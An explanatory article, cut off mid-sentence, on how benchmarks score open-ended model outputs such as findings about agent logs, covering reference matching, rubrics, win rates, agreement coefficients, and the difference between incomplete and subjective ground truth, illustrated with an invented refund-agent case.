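# Incomplete and Subjective Ground Truth in Benchmarks of Open-Ended Model Outputs

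## How open-ended outputs are scored

Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for scoring the outputs. Scoring is easy for many tasks because someone can write down the right answer in advance. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls these tasks closed-form. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 expert-written science questions with one correct option each, and HumanEval runs a model's code against unit tests, which pass or fail.

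An open-ended task has no single correct answer, because many different code reviews, research ideas or reports can be good responses to the same request. Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) point out in *DIVERGE* that open-ended search questions may have unlimited reasonable answers, so nobody can collect all the valid ones beforehand. Both kinds of scoring can be used in a single field. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) checks program behaviour with tests generated from human reviews, whereas most other code-review benchmarks use the human comments themselves as ground truth, meaning whatever counts as correct in scoring.

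Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent (a language model that can call tools) to handle refund requests. The team that maintains the agent gives the logs of 200 runs to another model and asks for a list of findings. A question such as "What should we know about how the agent fails?" is open-ended, whereas "How many runs ended in a timeout?" is closed. Annotators, the people who write reference answers or rate outputs for a benchmark, have read the same logs and written down eight findings of their own, called reference annotations. One is that the agent resends the identical request up to nine times when the payment service returns an error.

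*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 148 agent logs in which four annotators labeled 841 errors.

### Four ways to score a list of findings

**Matching against references.** Annotators write a list of known defects in advance. Scoring then requires deciding whether a model's comment reports the same defect as an item on the list. Counting shared words works poorly because the same defect can be described in very different words. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which introduces a code-review benchmark, describes how valid comments get missed this way. It instead uses an LLM judge, a large language model that grades the outputs of other models. The judge gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a comment identifies a particular known defect.

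Benchmark designers choose how strict to make that question. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), another code-review benchmark, a match requires the same underlying issue, in the same file or functional area, leading to the same kind of code change. The references also don't have to come from people. In *Insights Generator*, Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) evaluate systems that write reports on agent logs, much like the model in the invented case. They had a judge merge the findings of all the competing systems into one reference list. They left the resulting score out of their main table because a list built from the systems' own findings doesn't measure those systems independently.

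**Grading by rubric.** A rubric is a list of criteria. For the refund agent it might include "names the tool call that failed" and "gives the number of affected runs", plus a negative criterion that deducts points, such as "blames the payment service for an error the agent caused". People's part is usually to write the criteria, which a judge then applies. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses HealthBench as a test case, a medical chat benchmark with 48,562 human-written criteria for 5,000 instances. Each criterion has a weight in the final score, but the judge does not see the weights. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) takes as its baseline the common set-up, in which the judge considers one criterion at a time, writes a short critique and then answers yes or no.

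**Rating on a scale.** A person or an LLM judge gives the output a number. Manglik and colleagues asked twelve experts to rate 23 findings from 1 to 5 on correctness, depth, evidence quality and actionability, without telling them which system had produced which finding. Hu and colleagues used an LLM judge, with five levels each for factual accuracy, evidence support, internal consistency and relevance to the question. This method doesn't need a reference list, but the scores depend a lot on what each rater takes a 4 to mean. Rating scales and rubrics can also overlap. In *Insights Generator*, the LLM judge's rubric is itself a score from 0 to 3 on each of several dimensions.

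**Choosing between two outputs.** The annotator or judge sees two reports and picks the better one, or declares a tie. The results are usually summarised as a win rate, with a tie counting as half a win. A system with six wins and two ties in ten rounds therefore has a win rate of 70%. Judges can favour whichever output they see first, so Pombal and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order swapped, and recorded a tie if the two runs produced different winners. A win rate also depends on the opposing systems, so a system that scores 70% against weak ones might score 30% against strong ones. It doesn't measure how many of the findings are true.

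The scoring method can change how large the difference between two systems looks. On spreadsheet tasks, Manglik and colleagues compared their own system with its closest competitor in three of these ways. In a tournament among all the systems, the two had win rates of 70.3% and 61.5%. On the judge's rubric they scored 1.20 and 1.12 out of 3, and the experts' ratings were 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, effectively a tie. This may be partly because the tournament judge compared whole reports, while the experts rated one finding at a time.

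### Precision, recall and F1

Three standard measures turn the counts from matching into scores. Suppose the model lists ten findings about the refund agent, the annotators list eight, and six of the model's findings each match a different one of the annotators' findings.

- Precision is the share of the model's findings that match a reference: 6/10 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of the references that the model found: 6/8 = 0.75.
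- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.90/1.35 = 0.67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. This is useful because either one alone is easy to inflate. A model that lists forty findings and hits all eight references has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.2. The ordinary average of these is 0.6, but F1 is 0.33. A model that lists only two findings, both matched, has a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40.

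The counts also depend on small scoring rules. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of models that review other models' work, credits each reference at most once. If the model reports the payment retries twice in different words, the repeat counts as a false positive, meaning a finding scored as wrong.

### How much annotators agree

All four methods lean on human judgment somewhere, so benchmark authors often have two or more annotators label the same items and measure how far they agree. Raw agreement, the share of items with identical labels, can mislead. Say annotators A and B go through 100 candidate findings about the refund agent and mark each one "report" or "leave out":

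| | B: report | B: leave out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: report** | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| **A: leave out** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 92 findings out of 100. But each of them says "report" 95% of the time, and two people who handed out labels at random at those rates would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 of the items. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as

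kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.16. It is low because the annotators mostly disagree about which findings to drop. A and B each want to drop five, but only one finding is common to both sets. If each annotator had instead marked half the findings "report", and they had still agreed on 92, expected agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.84. The *Guide* gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for acceptable agreement and 0.8 for strong agreement. The same 92% agreement can produce a kappa below or above both thresholds, so kappa is hard to interpret without the label frequencies.

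Kappa can be zero or negative even when raters agree on most items. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates summaries of legal reasoning, two sets of ratings of summary form were identical in 78.6% of cases and never more than one point apart, yet kappa was −0.11. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed for 13 of 14 models. If the 13 shared scores are all the same, the agreement expected by chance is also 13/14, so kappa is zero. A low kappa from so few items with such uniform scores is weak evidence that the raters judge differently.

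Statisticians have proposed alternatives to kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that many coefficients share kappa's form and differ only in the expected-agreement term. PABAK fixes that term at 0.5, which would turn the 0.16 above into 0.84. Gwet's AC1 also tends to stay high when one label dominates. Because these two use different baselines, they measure something different from kappa rather than correcting it. Krippendorff's alpha, common in annotation studies, works with any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. It was 0.10 for the expert ratings in *Insights Generator*.

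Kappa and alpha measure agreement on single items, but a benchmark's users mostly care about how the systems rank. A rank correlation measures how similarly two scorings order the same systems, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's rho compares the ranks, and Kendall's tau counts the pairs of systems that both scorings put in the same order. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranked 11 code-review tools by human judgments of accuracy and by automated precision, and Spearman's rho between the two rankings was 0.688.

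### The gold-label assumption and its two failures

If a model reports ten findings and its precision is 0.60, concluding that four of them are wrong assumes that every item has a single correct response, called the gold label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) describes this assumption for multiple-choice and question-answering tasks. Benchmark authors often obtain the gold label by merging several people's answers, for instance by majority vote.

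For a list of findings, the gold-label assumption has two parts. The first is that a finding's validity doesn't depend on who is asking, so there is a single set V of valid findings. The second is that the reference list R contains all of these findings and no others, so R = V.

One of the model's four unmatched findings is that the agent reads a purchase date of 03/04 as 4 March when the customer meant 3 April, and so rejects some returns as late. The logs confirm this. Every annotator would accept the finding immediately, but none noticed the problem while reading 200 logs. This is *incompleteness*: there is still one V, but the references R leave out some answers in it that the annotators themselves would accept.

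Benchmarks score unmatched findings in incompatible ways. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the references are errors planted by a model. Each artifact may also contain earlier errors, and correctly reporting one of those counts as a false positive. For this reason, *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review, does not report precision and measures only how many known findings each reviewer recovers. *SWE-PRBench* has a separate label, "plausible", for comments that are factually correct and reasonable but match nothing a human reviewer wrote. An unmatched finding about the refund agent would therefore count as an error, be left out of the score, or be labeled plausible, depending on which procedure the team used.

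The other failure is *subjectivity*, which means that whether an answer is acceptable depends on who judges it and for what purpose. It can affect even the answers in the reference list. One of the two references that the model missed is the finding that the agent loads a customer's entire order history before answering even the simplest question, which makes each run more expensive. The maintainer who pays the bill wants to know this, but a colleague whose job is to stop wrong refunds considers it clutter. They agree that the finding is true but disagree about whether it belongs in the report, so each maintainer has a separate V. Omitting the finding lowers the model's recall even though the colleague sees no value in it.

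*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026), a survey of systems that draw insights from tables, defines an insight as something that connects what the data show to what a particular person already understands. The survey also found that in all but two of the benchmarks it analysed, most inputs allow more than one interpretation, yet scoring largely relies on a single reference.

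Incompleteness and subjectivity can occur separately. The date finding is undisputed but missing from the references, while the cost finding is included but disputed. Guerdan and colleagues give an even clearer example of subjectivity alone. Raters must decide whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read it as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan and answer no, while a Dutch rater may know the word as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. The form offers only these two answers, so no possible answer is missing, yet reasonable people still disagree. Incompleteness alone could occur if the refund agent had a single maintainer with settled priorities. There would be no one left to disagree, but the annotators could still overlook the date problem.

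Search engine researchers drew the same distinction decades ago. Their test collections consist of documents, queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant to which query. *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2002) reviewed the assumptions behind these collections, and Voorhees's slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, name two problems with the judgments: "inconsistency", when different assessors judge the same document differently, and "incompleteness", when nobody has judged some of the documents. A document collection is finite, so with enough money someone could judge all of it, but nobody can list every finding that a model might report about 200 logs.

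The two problems also require different work. More time reading the logs would probably have revealed the date problem, but it would not settle whether the team wants to hear about costs. To find out which problem an unmatched finding presents, a benchmark author can show it to several annotators. If they all accept it, the list was incomplete. If they disagree, the finding may depend on purpose or taste, or one of them may have misread the logs.

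## Value, actionability and novelty as judgments

Anyone with the logs can check whether a finding about the refund agent is true. Benchmarks of open-ended outputs usually also score whether an output is valuable, actionable or novel, which nobody can determine from the output alone. Value depends on a purpose and its stakes, actionability depends on the reader's position, and novelty depends on the earlier work the output is compared with and the date of that comparison.

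Suppose three people read the finding that the agent resends the identical request up to nine times when the payment service returns an error. The maintainer looks after the agent's code, the controller has to stop wrong refunds, and the payment engineer works on the payment service, which belongs to another team. All three have seen the logs and accept the finding as true.

### Value

The value of a finding is how much it helps a particular reader with a particular purpose, given what is at stake. For the controller, the value depends on whether two of the nine requests can go through. If they can, customers are refunded twice, and this may be the most important item in the report. If the payment service discards duplicates, the controller loses nothing by not hearing about it. The payment engineer worries about load, because nine requests arrive instead of one when the service is already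 failing. The maintainer gets slower answers and a slightly larger bill. If the three rated the finding from 1 to 5, they could answer 5, 4 and 2 and all be right.

Benchmark authors can narrow such differences by giving every rater the same task and choosing raters who do the same job. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did both. It contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation saw the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one by a human expert and the others by models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Graders judged correctness, and often also structure, style, format and relevance.

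Two human graders agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with humans 65.7% of the time. Each grader judged whether the model's work was better, the human's was better or the two were tied. In both figures, matching verdicts count as full agreement, a tie against a win for either side counts as half, and opposite wins count as none.

Neither figure corrects for chance. On this measure, two graders who vote at random with the same tendencies agree at least 50% of the time, so 70.8% corresponds to at most 0.42 on a scale like kappa's. Chance agreement is higher when one side wins most of the comparisons. GPT-4o beat the human expert in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 39.0%. Ignoring ties, random voting at those rates would produce 78% agreement on GPT-4o's work and 52% on GPT-5's. Patwardhan and colleagues found higher agreement for weaker models, which they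 explain by saying these models' work is easier to tell from an expert's, but chance alone would also raise agreement for weaker models. They argue that kappa and alpha fit their data less well because the verdicts are ordered, which isn't very convincing, since alpha can handle ordered scores.

In a follow-up, other experts from the same occupation rated how badly GPT-5 had failed on tasks it had lost to the human expert. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original verdict and thought the model's work was better. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category that includes failures like a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. A win rate counts each of these as one loss, so it barely reflects how serious the failures were.

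It also doesn't show what the graders were weighing. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Someone presenting the slides and someone approving the numbers could reasonably prefer different models.

These figures are from 2025. The human agreement rate should stay fairly accurate because it mostly reflects the graders and the tasks, though it will change as models approach expert quality. The automated grader's rate is specific to one grader, which agreed less with humans on outputs from OpenAI's own stronger models.

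LLM judges can agree fairly well on value. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents read recent papers on language processing and propose 415 small follow-up experiments. Other models ran the experiments, and three LLM auditors rated the research value of each from 0 to 3. Kappa between pairs of auditors was 0.56 to 0.69, with partial credit for near misses. The auditors agreed less on whether each experiment had followed its plan, with a kappa of only 0.09 to 0.32, even though that question sounds more factual.

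Skewed labels probably explain much of the low kappa, since by majority vote the auditors found at least 369 of 412 completed experiments faithful. Kappa alone doesn't establish whether a question is subjective or objective. Kanke's auditors had already seen the experiments' results, and they tended to favour experiments with clear ones. There was no human baseline, so researchers might apply quite different standards.

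### Actionability

A finding is actionable for someone who has the authority, skill, time and money to act on it, and nothing more urgent to do. The maintainer could cap the retries in an afternoon. The payment engineer can't change the agent's code but could make the service reject repeated requests. The controller can do neither, and can only look for double refunds. Priorities matter as much as skills. If the shop freezes all code changes before Christmas, the maintainer can't act on the finding until January, even though its text hasn't changed.

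In their rating study, Manglik and colleagues defined an actionable finding as one whose suggested improvement was concrete, in proportion to the evidence and unlikely to fit only the cases at hand. The definition did not specify a reader. Twelve experts rated 23 findings from two reports on the same 250 spreadsheet logs. Eleven findings came from Insights Generator, a system the team had built at Scale AI, and twelve from CC Subagents, in which the coding tool Claude Code delegates parts of the analysis to subagents. The experts gave the two reports almost the same scores for actionability (4.22 and 4.17 out of 5) and almost the same overall averages (4.25 and 4.22).

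The findings differed little in actionability, so an alpha of 0.10 does not necessarily mean that the experts disagreed almost completely. Judging by the standard errors, the findings' average actionability scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. When all the items are about equally good, small differences in the experts' taste outweigh the differences between items, which lowers alpha.

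Averaging over many raters helps. The team reports an intraclass correlation of 0.60 for the average of all twelve experts, which estimates how far a score reflects the finding and not the people who happened to rate it. The standard formula for averaging is

reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one rater. Working backwards from 0.60 with twelve raters gives an r of about 0.11. At that level, the team would have needed about 32 experts per finding to reach 0.80.

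They also tested whether people could use the reports. They recruited twelve professional software engineers who develop LLM agents and randomly assigned six to receive the Insights Generator report and six the CC Subagents report. None of the engineers knew which system had written their report. Each had 90 minutes and a coding assistant to improve the prompts and control loop of a spreadsheet agent. The team then ran each engineer's agent three times on 100 new tasks.

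The unmodified agent solved 27.0% of the tasks. The average rose to 43.2% with the CC Subagents report, a gain of 16.2 percentage points, and to 57.4% with the Insights Generator report, a gain of 30.4 points. The 14.2-point difference between the groups is more reliable than either gain, because the paper is inconsistent about which model the agent ran on. If the baseline used a different model, both gains are inaccurate, but the comparison between the groups is still fair. With only twelve engineers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 25 points.

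Manglik and colleagues trusted this outcome over the ratings, mainly because the ratings were too noisy to support a conclusion either way. None of the differences was statistically significant. Two features of the design also support their choice. A program checked the spreadsheets cell by cell, so no rater's taste affected the scores, and the engineers worked with a whole report, while the raters saw one finding at a time. Twelve findings that each deserve a 4 can still repeat one another or miss the main problem.

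On another benchmark, LLM judges compared whole reports with and without the findings that an automated check had marked as unsupported by the logs. They preferred the unfiltered report in 13 of 16 rounds, which suggests that they reward reports for having more findings.

I would expect most benchmark users to side with the outcome too.

However, this outcome also reflects a particular purpose, raising the share of tasks solved. The finding that the refund agent loads a customer's entire order history would get no credit in such an experiment, because fixing it saves money without solving more tasks. Everyone in a group also read the same single report, so the result compares two reports as much as two systems. Neither report helped much when the team repeated the experiment with eight engineers per group on APEX-Agents, a set of long professional tasks. The averages were 20.5% and 18.4%,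 against 19.4% for the unmodified agent.

The results also varied a lot from reader to reader. Among the six engineers who read the same CC Subagents report, the agents' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, against less than 4 points in the other group. Repeated runs of one engineer's agent differed much less than that. In a separate test, the team replaced the engineers with a coding agent that revised the spreadsheet agent over several rounds. The revised agent's pass rate was 0.78 with no report, 0.79 with CC Subagents reports and 0.84 with Insights Generator reports. The CC Subagents reports added little because the coding agent could find most of the fixes without them.

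Another way to avoid ratings is to define actionability by what people later did. Zhao, Cao and Ling (2026), in *Where Research Ideation Begins*, count a paper's limitation as actionable if a later paper attributes it to the earlier work and tries to address it in its main contribution. The limitation must also be specific and consistent with the earlier paper. Two annotators audited 400 of the records and found that 87% met every criterion, with a kappa of 0.74. Agreement is easier here because the annotators compare documents rather than imagine what a reader might do.

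Zhao and colleagues' definition reduces subjectivity but makes the list of limitations incomplete. They note that later citations record the responses that happened to follow, not every valid limitation. A serious problem that nobody had the computing power to tackle would be missing.

### Novelty

An output is novel relative to a set of earlier work as of some date. The retry finding is new to the maintainer and the controller, but not to the payment engineer, who has watched repeated requests arrive for weeks. It is also not new to the world, since software engineers have long known that programs that retry immediately can overwhelm a struggling service.

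In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Benchmark designers similarly have to decide which readers an output should be new to. It is usually most useful to compare a report on logs with what the team already knows, such as its list of open issues, and a research idea with the published literature.

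Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, used this dependence to test automated novelty checks. They reworded 95 published papers into 380 new-looking proposals and gave the checks each proposal with a pool of up to 20 papers. A check should reject a proposal when the pool contains its source paper and pass it when that paper is removed. Their own check, ClaimNov, rejected 367 of the 380 proposals when the source paper was present. It wrongly rejected 1.5% of 400 other ideas that were absent from the earlier papers and that researchers later published, at least in part.

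ClaimNov examines a proposal one claim at a time, because even very original papers repeat earlier work in some of their contributions. The researchers inserted one known contribution into each of 100 novel proposals. ClaimNov still passed 91 of them, while the strongest existing check passed 76. Whether to call such a mixture "novel" depends on how much old material one is willing to tolerate, which even a complete literature search wouldn't settle.

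Judging novelty from memory can give different results from judging it against retrieved papers. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges score research ideas for originality without any search, then score how little of each proposed method already appeared in related papers found by a search. One set of ideas came from prompting GPT-5.4 once, and another from the idea stage of The AI Scientist, an automated research system, running on the same model. The single-prompt ideas scored much higher on originality, 6.38 to 4.69 out of 10. They scored lower against the literature, 5.36 to 5.81, but that gap is much smaller and, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.25, could be due to chance. The two scores also measure somewhat different things, so the search may not be the only cause of the difference.

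A search can also miss earlier work. *Navigating Ideation Space* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to combine conflicting answers through "probabilistic opinion pooling". Experts gave it 5.67 out of 10 for novelty, while the paper's automated scorer gave it 9.79. The technique is old, but the search missed the match because the existing literature calls it "linear opinion pooling".

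A proposal can be correctly judged new and still be an obvious next step. The papers in Kanke's study were weeks or a few months old, so hardly any follow-up work existed. Kanke asked models to read each paper and list the obvious next experiments, and 44% of the agents' proposals matched something on those lists. Most of the matching proposals still counted as new because nobody had published them yet. The LLM judges considered 194 experiments sound, valuable and new, but LLM reviewers found that only 73 of these went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

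### How far judges agree on novelty

Three of these and related studies report agreement coefficients. *Navigating Ideation Space* analyzes experts' novelty ratings of 98 research ideas from an existing dataset. Kanke had two LLM judges search for precedents for each proposed experiment. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025), two of the authors compared ideas with a supplied set of papers, then repeated the comparison under stricter instructions.

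| Study | Judges | Items | Possible answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Shen and colleagues | Several experts per idea | 98 ideas | 1 to 10 | alpha 0.236 |
| Kanke | Two LLMs, each with its own search | 415 experiments | Equivalent, close variant, distinct | kappa 0.27 |
| Shahid and colleagues, first round | Two authors, supplied papers | 51 ideas | Novel, moderately novel, not novel | kappa 0.64 |
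| Shahid and colleagues, second round | As before, supplied papers only | 51 ideas, 17 of them repeated | Novel, not novel | kappa 0.68 |

The experts who rated the 98 ideas differed by 1.8 points on average. They gave identical scores in 19.6% of pairs and came within one point in 49.1%. If they had picked scores from 1 to 10 at random, 10% of pairs would have matched and 28% would have been within a point. Real ratings tend to bunch in the middle, which raises the chance level, so the experts did better than chance but not by a wide margin.

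Kanke's kappa of 0.27 looks about as poor, but the label counts suggest a different kind of disagreement, in which the judges largely agreed about the clearest cases but one was much stricter. Claude Opus 5.5 called 387 of the 415 experiments distinct and 28 close variants. GPT-6.1 Sol called 298 distinct, 115 close variants and 2 equivalent to existing work. With totals that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded 0.31. A kappa of 0.27 implies that the judges gave the same label to about 77% of the experiments. It also implies that GPT-6.1 Sol flagged as not distinct about 25 of the 28 experiments that Claude Opus 5.5 had flagged, plus about 90 others.

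In Shahid and colleagues' first round, the two authors sometimes drew on their wider knowledge of the field because the supplied papers were often not enough. They also found it hard to separate "novel" from "moderately novel". For the second round, they dropped the middle category and agreed to use only the supplied papers. They defined an idea as novel if it differed from every supplied paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combined these in a unique way, or applied them to a new domain.

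Kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.68, but this is weak evidence that the changes worked, because the margin of error on each kappa is roughly 0.2 with 51 ideas, and the two rounds used partly different ideas. The eight remaining disagreements are more informative. Four arose because one author had overlooked a detail in a paper, and two because the authors differed over whether a subtle contribution was enough. The authors did not explain the other two.

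Peer reviewers disagree for similar reasons. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) studied the reviews of 182 submissions to a machine learning conference in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*. Pairs of reviewers reached the same conclusion about novelty 62.8% of the time. For one submission, half the reviewers looked at the method and half at the application, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions. For a paper on protein design, reviewers who knew the field's history recognised earlier work in what others took to be new. Some reviewers also judged a paper as a whole, while others went through its technical details.

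The 62.8% figure warrants some caution. The researchers used an LLM to condense each reviewer's scattered comments into one assessment, and an LLM judge to determine whether two assessments agreed. They also selected papers whose reviews discussed novelty a lot, and those papers may well be more contested than average.

These results use different answer scales, so they don't show that authors with supplied papers agree more than twice as well as recruited experts. Changing the scale alone can raise or lower agreement. Two experts who score an idea 6 and 9 disagree on a ten-point scale, but both call it novel if the cutoff is 5.5. Experts who score it 5 and 6 nearly agree on the ten-point scale but disagree completely about the label. Alpha for ordered scores accounts for the size of a disagreement, whereas ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike.

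The choice of items also affects the coefficients, since the same judges produce higher ones on a set of obvious copies and obviously original ideas than on a set of ideas of middling originality. Shahid and colleagues were also applying criteria they had worked out together, which people recruited from outside had no chance to do. *Navigating Ideation Space* also reports a kappa of 0.64, the same as in Shahid and colleagues' first round, but that kappa measures two annotators' agreement on the relevance of retrieved papers.

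### What a sharper definition can fix

A definition can ensure that all raters answer the same question. For the refund agent, "Is this finding novel?" could become "Does anything on the team's issue list of 1 December already describe this?", and "Is it actionable?" could become "Could the maintainer fix this within a week, without another team's approval?" For value, raters who know how many refunds the agent handles and what a wrong one costs could decide whether they would delay the next release to fix the problem. The controller and the payment engineer could answer all three questions on the maintainer's behalf, and would probably agree more often than if each answered for themselves.

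Better wording does not prevent oversights. Four of the eight disagreements in Shahid and colleagues' second round came from a missed detail, and the remedy for that is more time with the papers or a third reader. Better wording also leaves borderline cases unresolved. Kanke told both LLM judges that a close variant differs from existing work only in details and that the existing work largely settles the question, yet one judge flagged about four times as many experiments as the other. Examples near the line would probably help more than a longer definition. Even so, the graders in *GDPval* often disagreed, although they shared an occupation and worked from requests that experts mostly considered well specified.

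A precise definition can also produce agreement on something that users don't care about. Under Shahid and colleagues' rule, applying a known technique to a new domain makes an idea novel. The opinion-pooling proposal would therefore count as novel, although the experts who rated it were lukewarm for that very reason. A trivial remark about the refund agent also counts as novel under the issue-list test if nobody has written it down.

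Finally, someone has to choose which reader the findings are judged for. If the benchmark names the maintainer, raters can agree perfectly that the retry finding is minor, but their score would understate its importance to the controller, who may be paying out refunds twice.

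## When annotators disagree: mistakes and legitimate differences

Suppose ten people read the finding that the refund agent loads a customer's entire order history before answering even the simplest question. Six mark it "report" and four mark it "leave out". The four may have skimmed the logs and missed how often this happens. They may have misunderstood the wording, since "before answering" could mean before every message or only before the first. Or they may understand the finding and not care about running costs. The votes, and therefore the agreement coefficient, are the same in each case.

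Careless annotators need more time or training, and an unclear finding needs rewriting. Neither remedy helps if people want different things from the report. The benchmark author then has to choose whose wishes count or keep both answers. High agreement can also mislead. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which reviews 132 publications on annotation quality, warns that annotators may agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way.

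*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that raw agreement fell to 39% when a new annotator joined for the third round. The newcomer marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer clearly had a lower threshold, but these figures can't show whether the newcomer had misunderstood the task or the other two had stopped noticing milder stigma.

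### A model of the causes

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model that survey researchers have long used for errors in people's answers. In the first version, every item has one true label, and

probability that annotator i gives item j its true label on occasion t = Φ(μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt).

The function Φ turns any number into a probability. With the common logistic curve, 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. Chew and colleagues also use μ for the true label, but a label can't be added to a number, so in this sum μ works as a starting level that sets how likely an average annotator is to get an item right if nothing interferes. The other three terms are sources of error.

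| Term | What it captures | Refund example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| β, item difficulty | An item is hard for everyone | "Before answering" is unclear | Clarify the item or the instructions |
| ρ, annotator tendency | One person leans the same way on many items | Someone drops anything unrelated to refunds | Training and practice rounds |
| σ, momentary noise | The same person varies between occasions | Someone is tired after 150 findings | Shorter sessions, shuffled order |

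Suppose the true label of the cost finding is "report" and the starting level is 2.0, which gives an 88% chance of a correct answer. The unclear wording lowers the level by 1.2 to 0.8, or 69%. If the annotator tends to skip anything unrelated to refunds, the level drops by another 0.6 to 0.2, or 55%. If that annotator is also tired, this lowers the level by another 0.5 to −0.3, or 43%. The annotator will then probably answer "leave out", which is an error under the model.

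In the second version, each annotator has a true label of their own:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij.

Here μ_j is the shared view of the item, and δ_ij is a stable difference in how annotator i understands or values it. The three sources of error remain, because people can fail to express their own view. Chew and colleagues leave open exactly how the terms combine, so the following numbers are based on one simple way of combining them.

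A positive μ_ij means that the person's true label is "report". The shared view leans slightly towards reporting, at +0.2. The maintainer's δ is +1.0, which gives a total of 1.2 and a true label of "report". The controller's δ is −1.0, which gives a total of −0.8 and a true label of "leave out". If the unclear wording again leaves each of them with a 69% chance of giving their own true label, the controller votes "leave out" 69% of the time. All those votes are errors under the first version, whereas under the second the controller errs only in the other 31%, by voting "report".

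A single vote isn't enough to tell the two versions apart, since any of the terms could explain it. Votes from many people on many findings show which findings are hard and which people are strict. But someone has to ask the controller again to find out whether the vote reflected a stable view of this particular finding or a passing lapse. Chew and colleagues note that few datasets contain the repetition needed for a complete analysis.

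### What happened in VariErr

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents VariErr, a dataset built to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. The task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement is true, false or neither, given another text. Four annotators labeled 500 items, with more than one label allowed per item, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four reviewed all 1,933 pairs of labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who wrote them, and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counts as a mistake if none of the annotators who proposed it judged their own reason to make sense in this second round.

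One text says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. Four annotators judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5 against this text. Two answered "neither", because a lowest price doesn't determine the highest. One answered "true", but all four, including that annotator, later rejected this answer. One answered "false", because the text mentions cents and not dollars. That annotator later withdrew the reason, but two of the others found it sensible.

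Under the dataset's rule, "false" is a mistake even though two of the four annotators accepted it. If either of those two had proposed it and stood by it, it would have counted as a legitimate difference. With so few annotators, the result depends a lot on who happens to write what.

The annotators withdrew all support from 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%), which lowered the average from 1.76 labels per item to 1.50. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and to 0.69 when only labels accepted by at least two of the other three annotators were kept. This second filter removes the labels that the others didn't accept, so the rise in alpha isn't strong evidence that people came to agree. The average of 1.50 is more informative, because it means that mistakes explain only part of the disagreement and many items still had two labels that someone was willing to defend. The items came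 from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed, so an ordinary dataset would probably contain less variation.

Chew and colleagues scored these labels in two ways. When the standard was the group's consensus, errors varied more by item (standard deviation 0.74 on the model's scale) than by annotator (0.30). When the standard was each annotator's own later judgment, errors varied far more by annotator (1.19) than by item (0.05). The items that divided the group were not the ones on which individuals changed their minds, and people were somewhat less likely to withdraw a reason on ambiguous items.

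The odds that an annotator departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, but this nearly follows from the definition, since an item counts as ambiguous when annotators accept more than one label for it. The estimate of momentary noise is also weak, because its two "trials" are a single label scored by two rules, not two answers from the same person.

To decide which version of the model fits a task, Chew and colleagues look at who accepts whose reasons:

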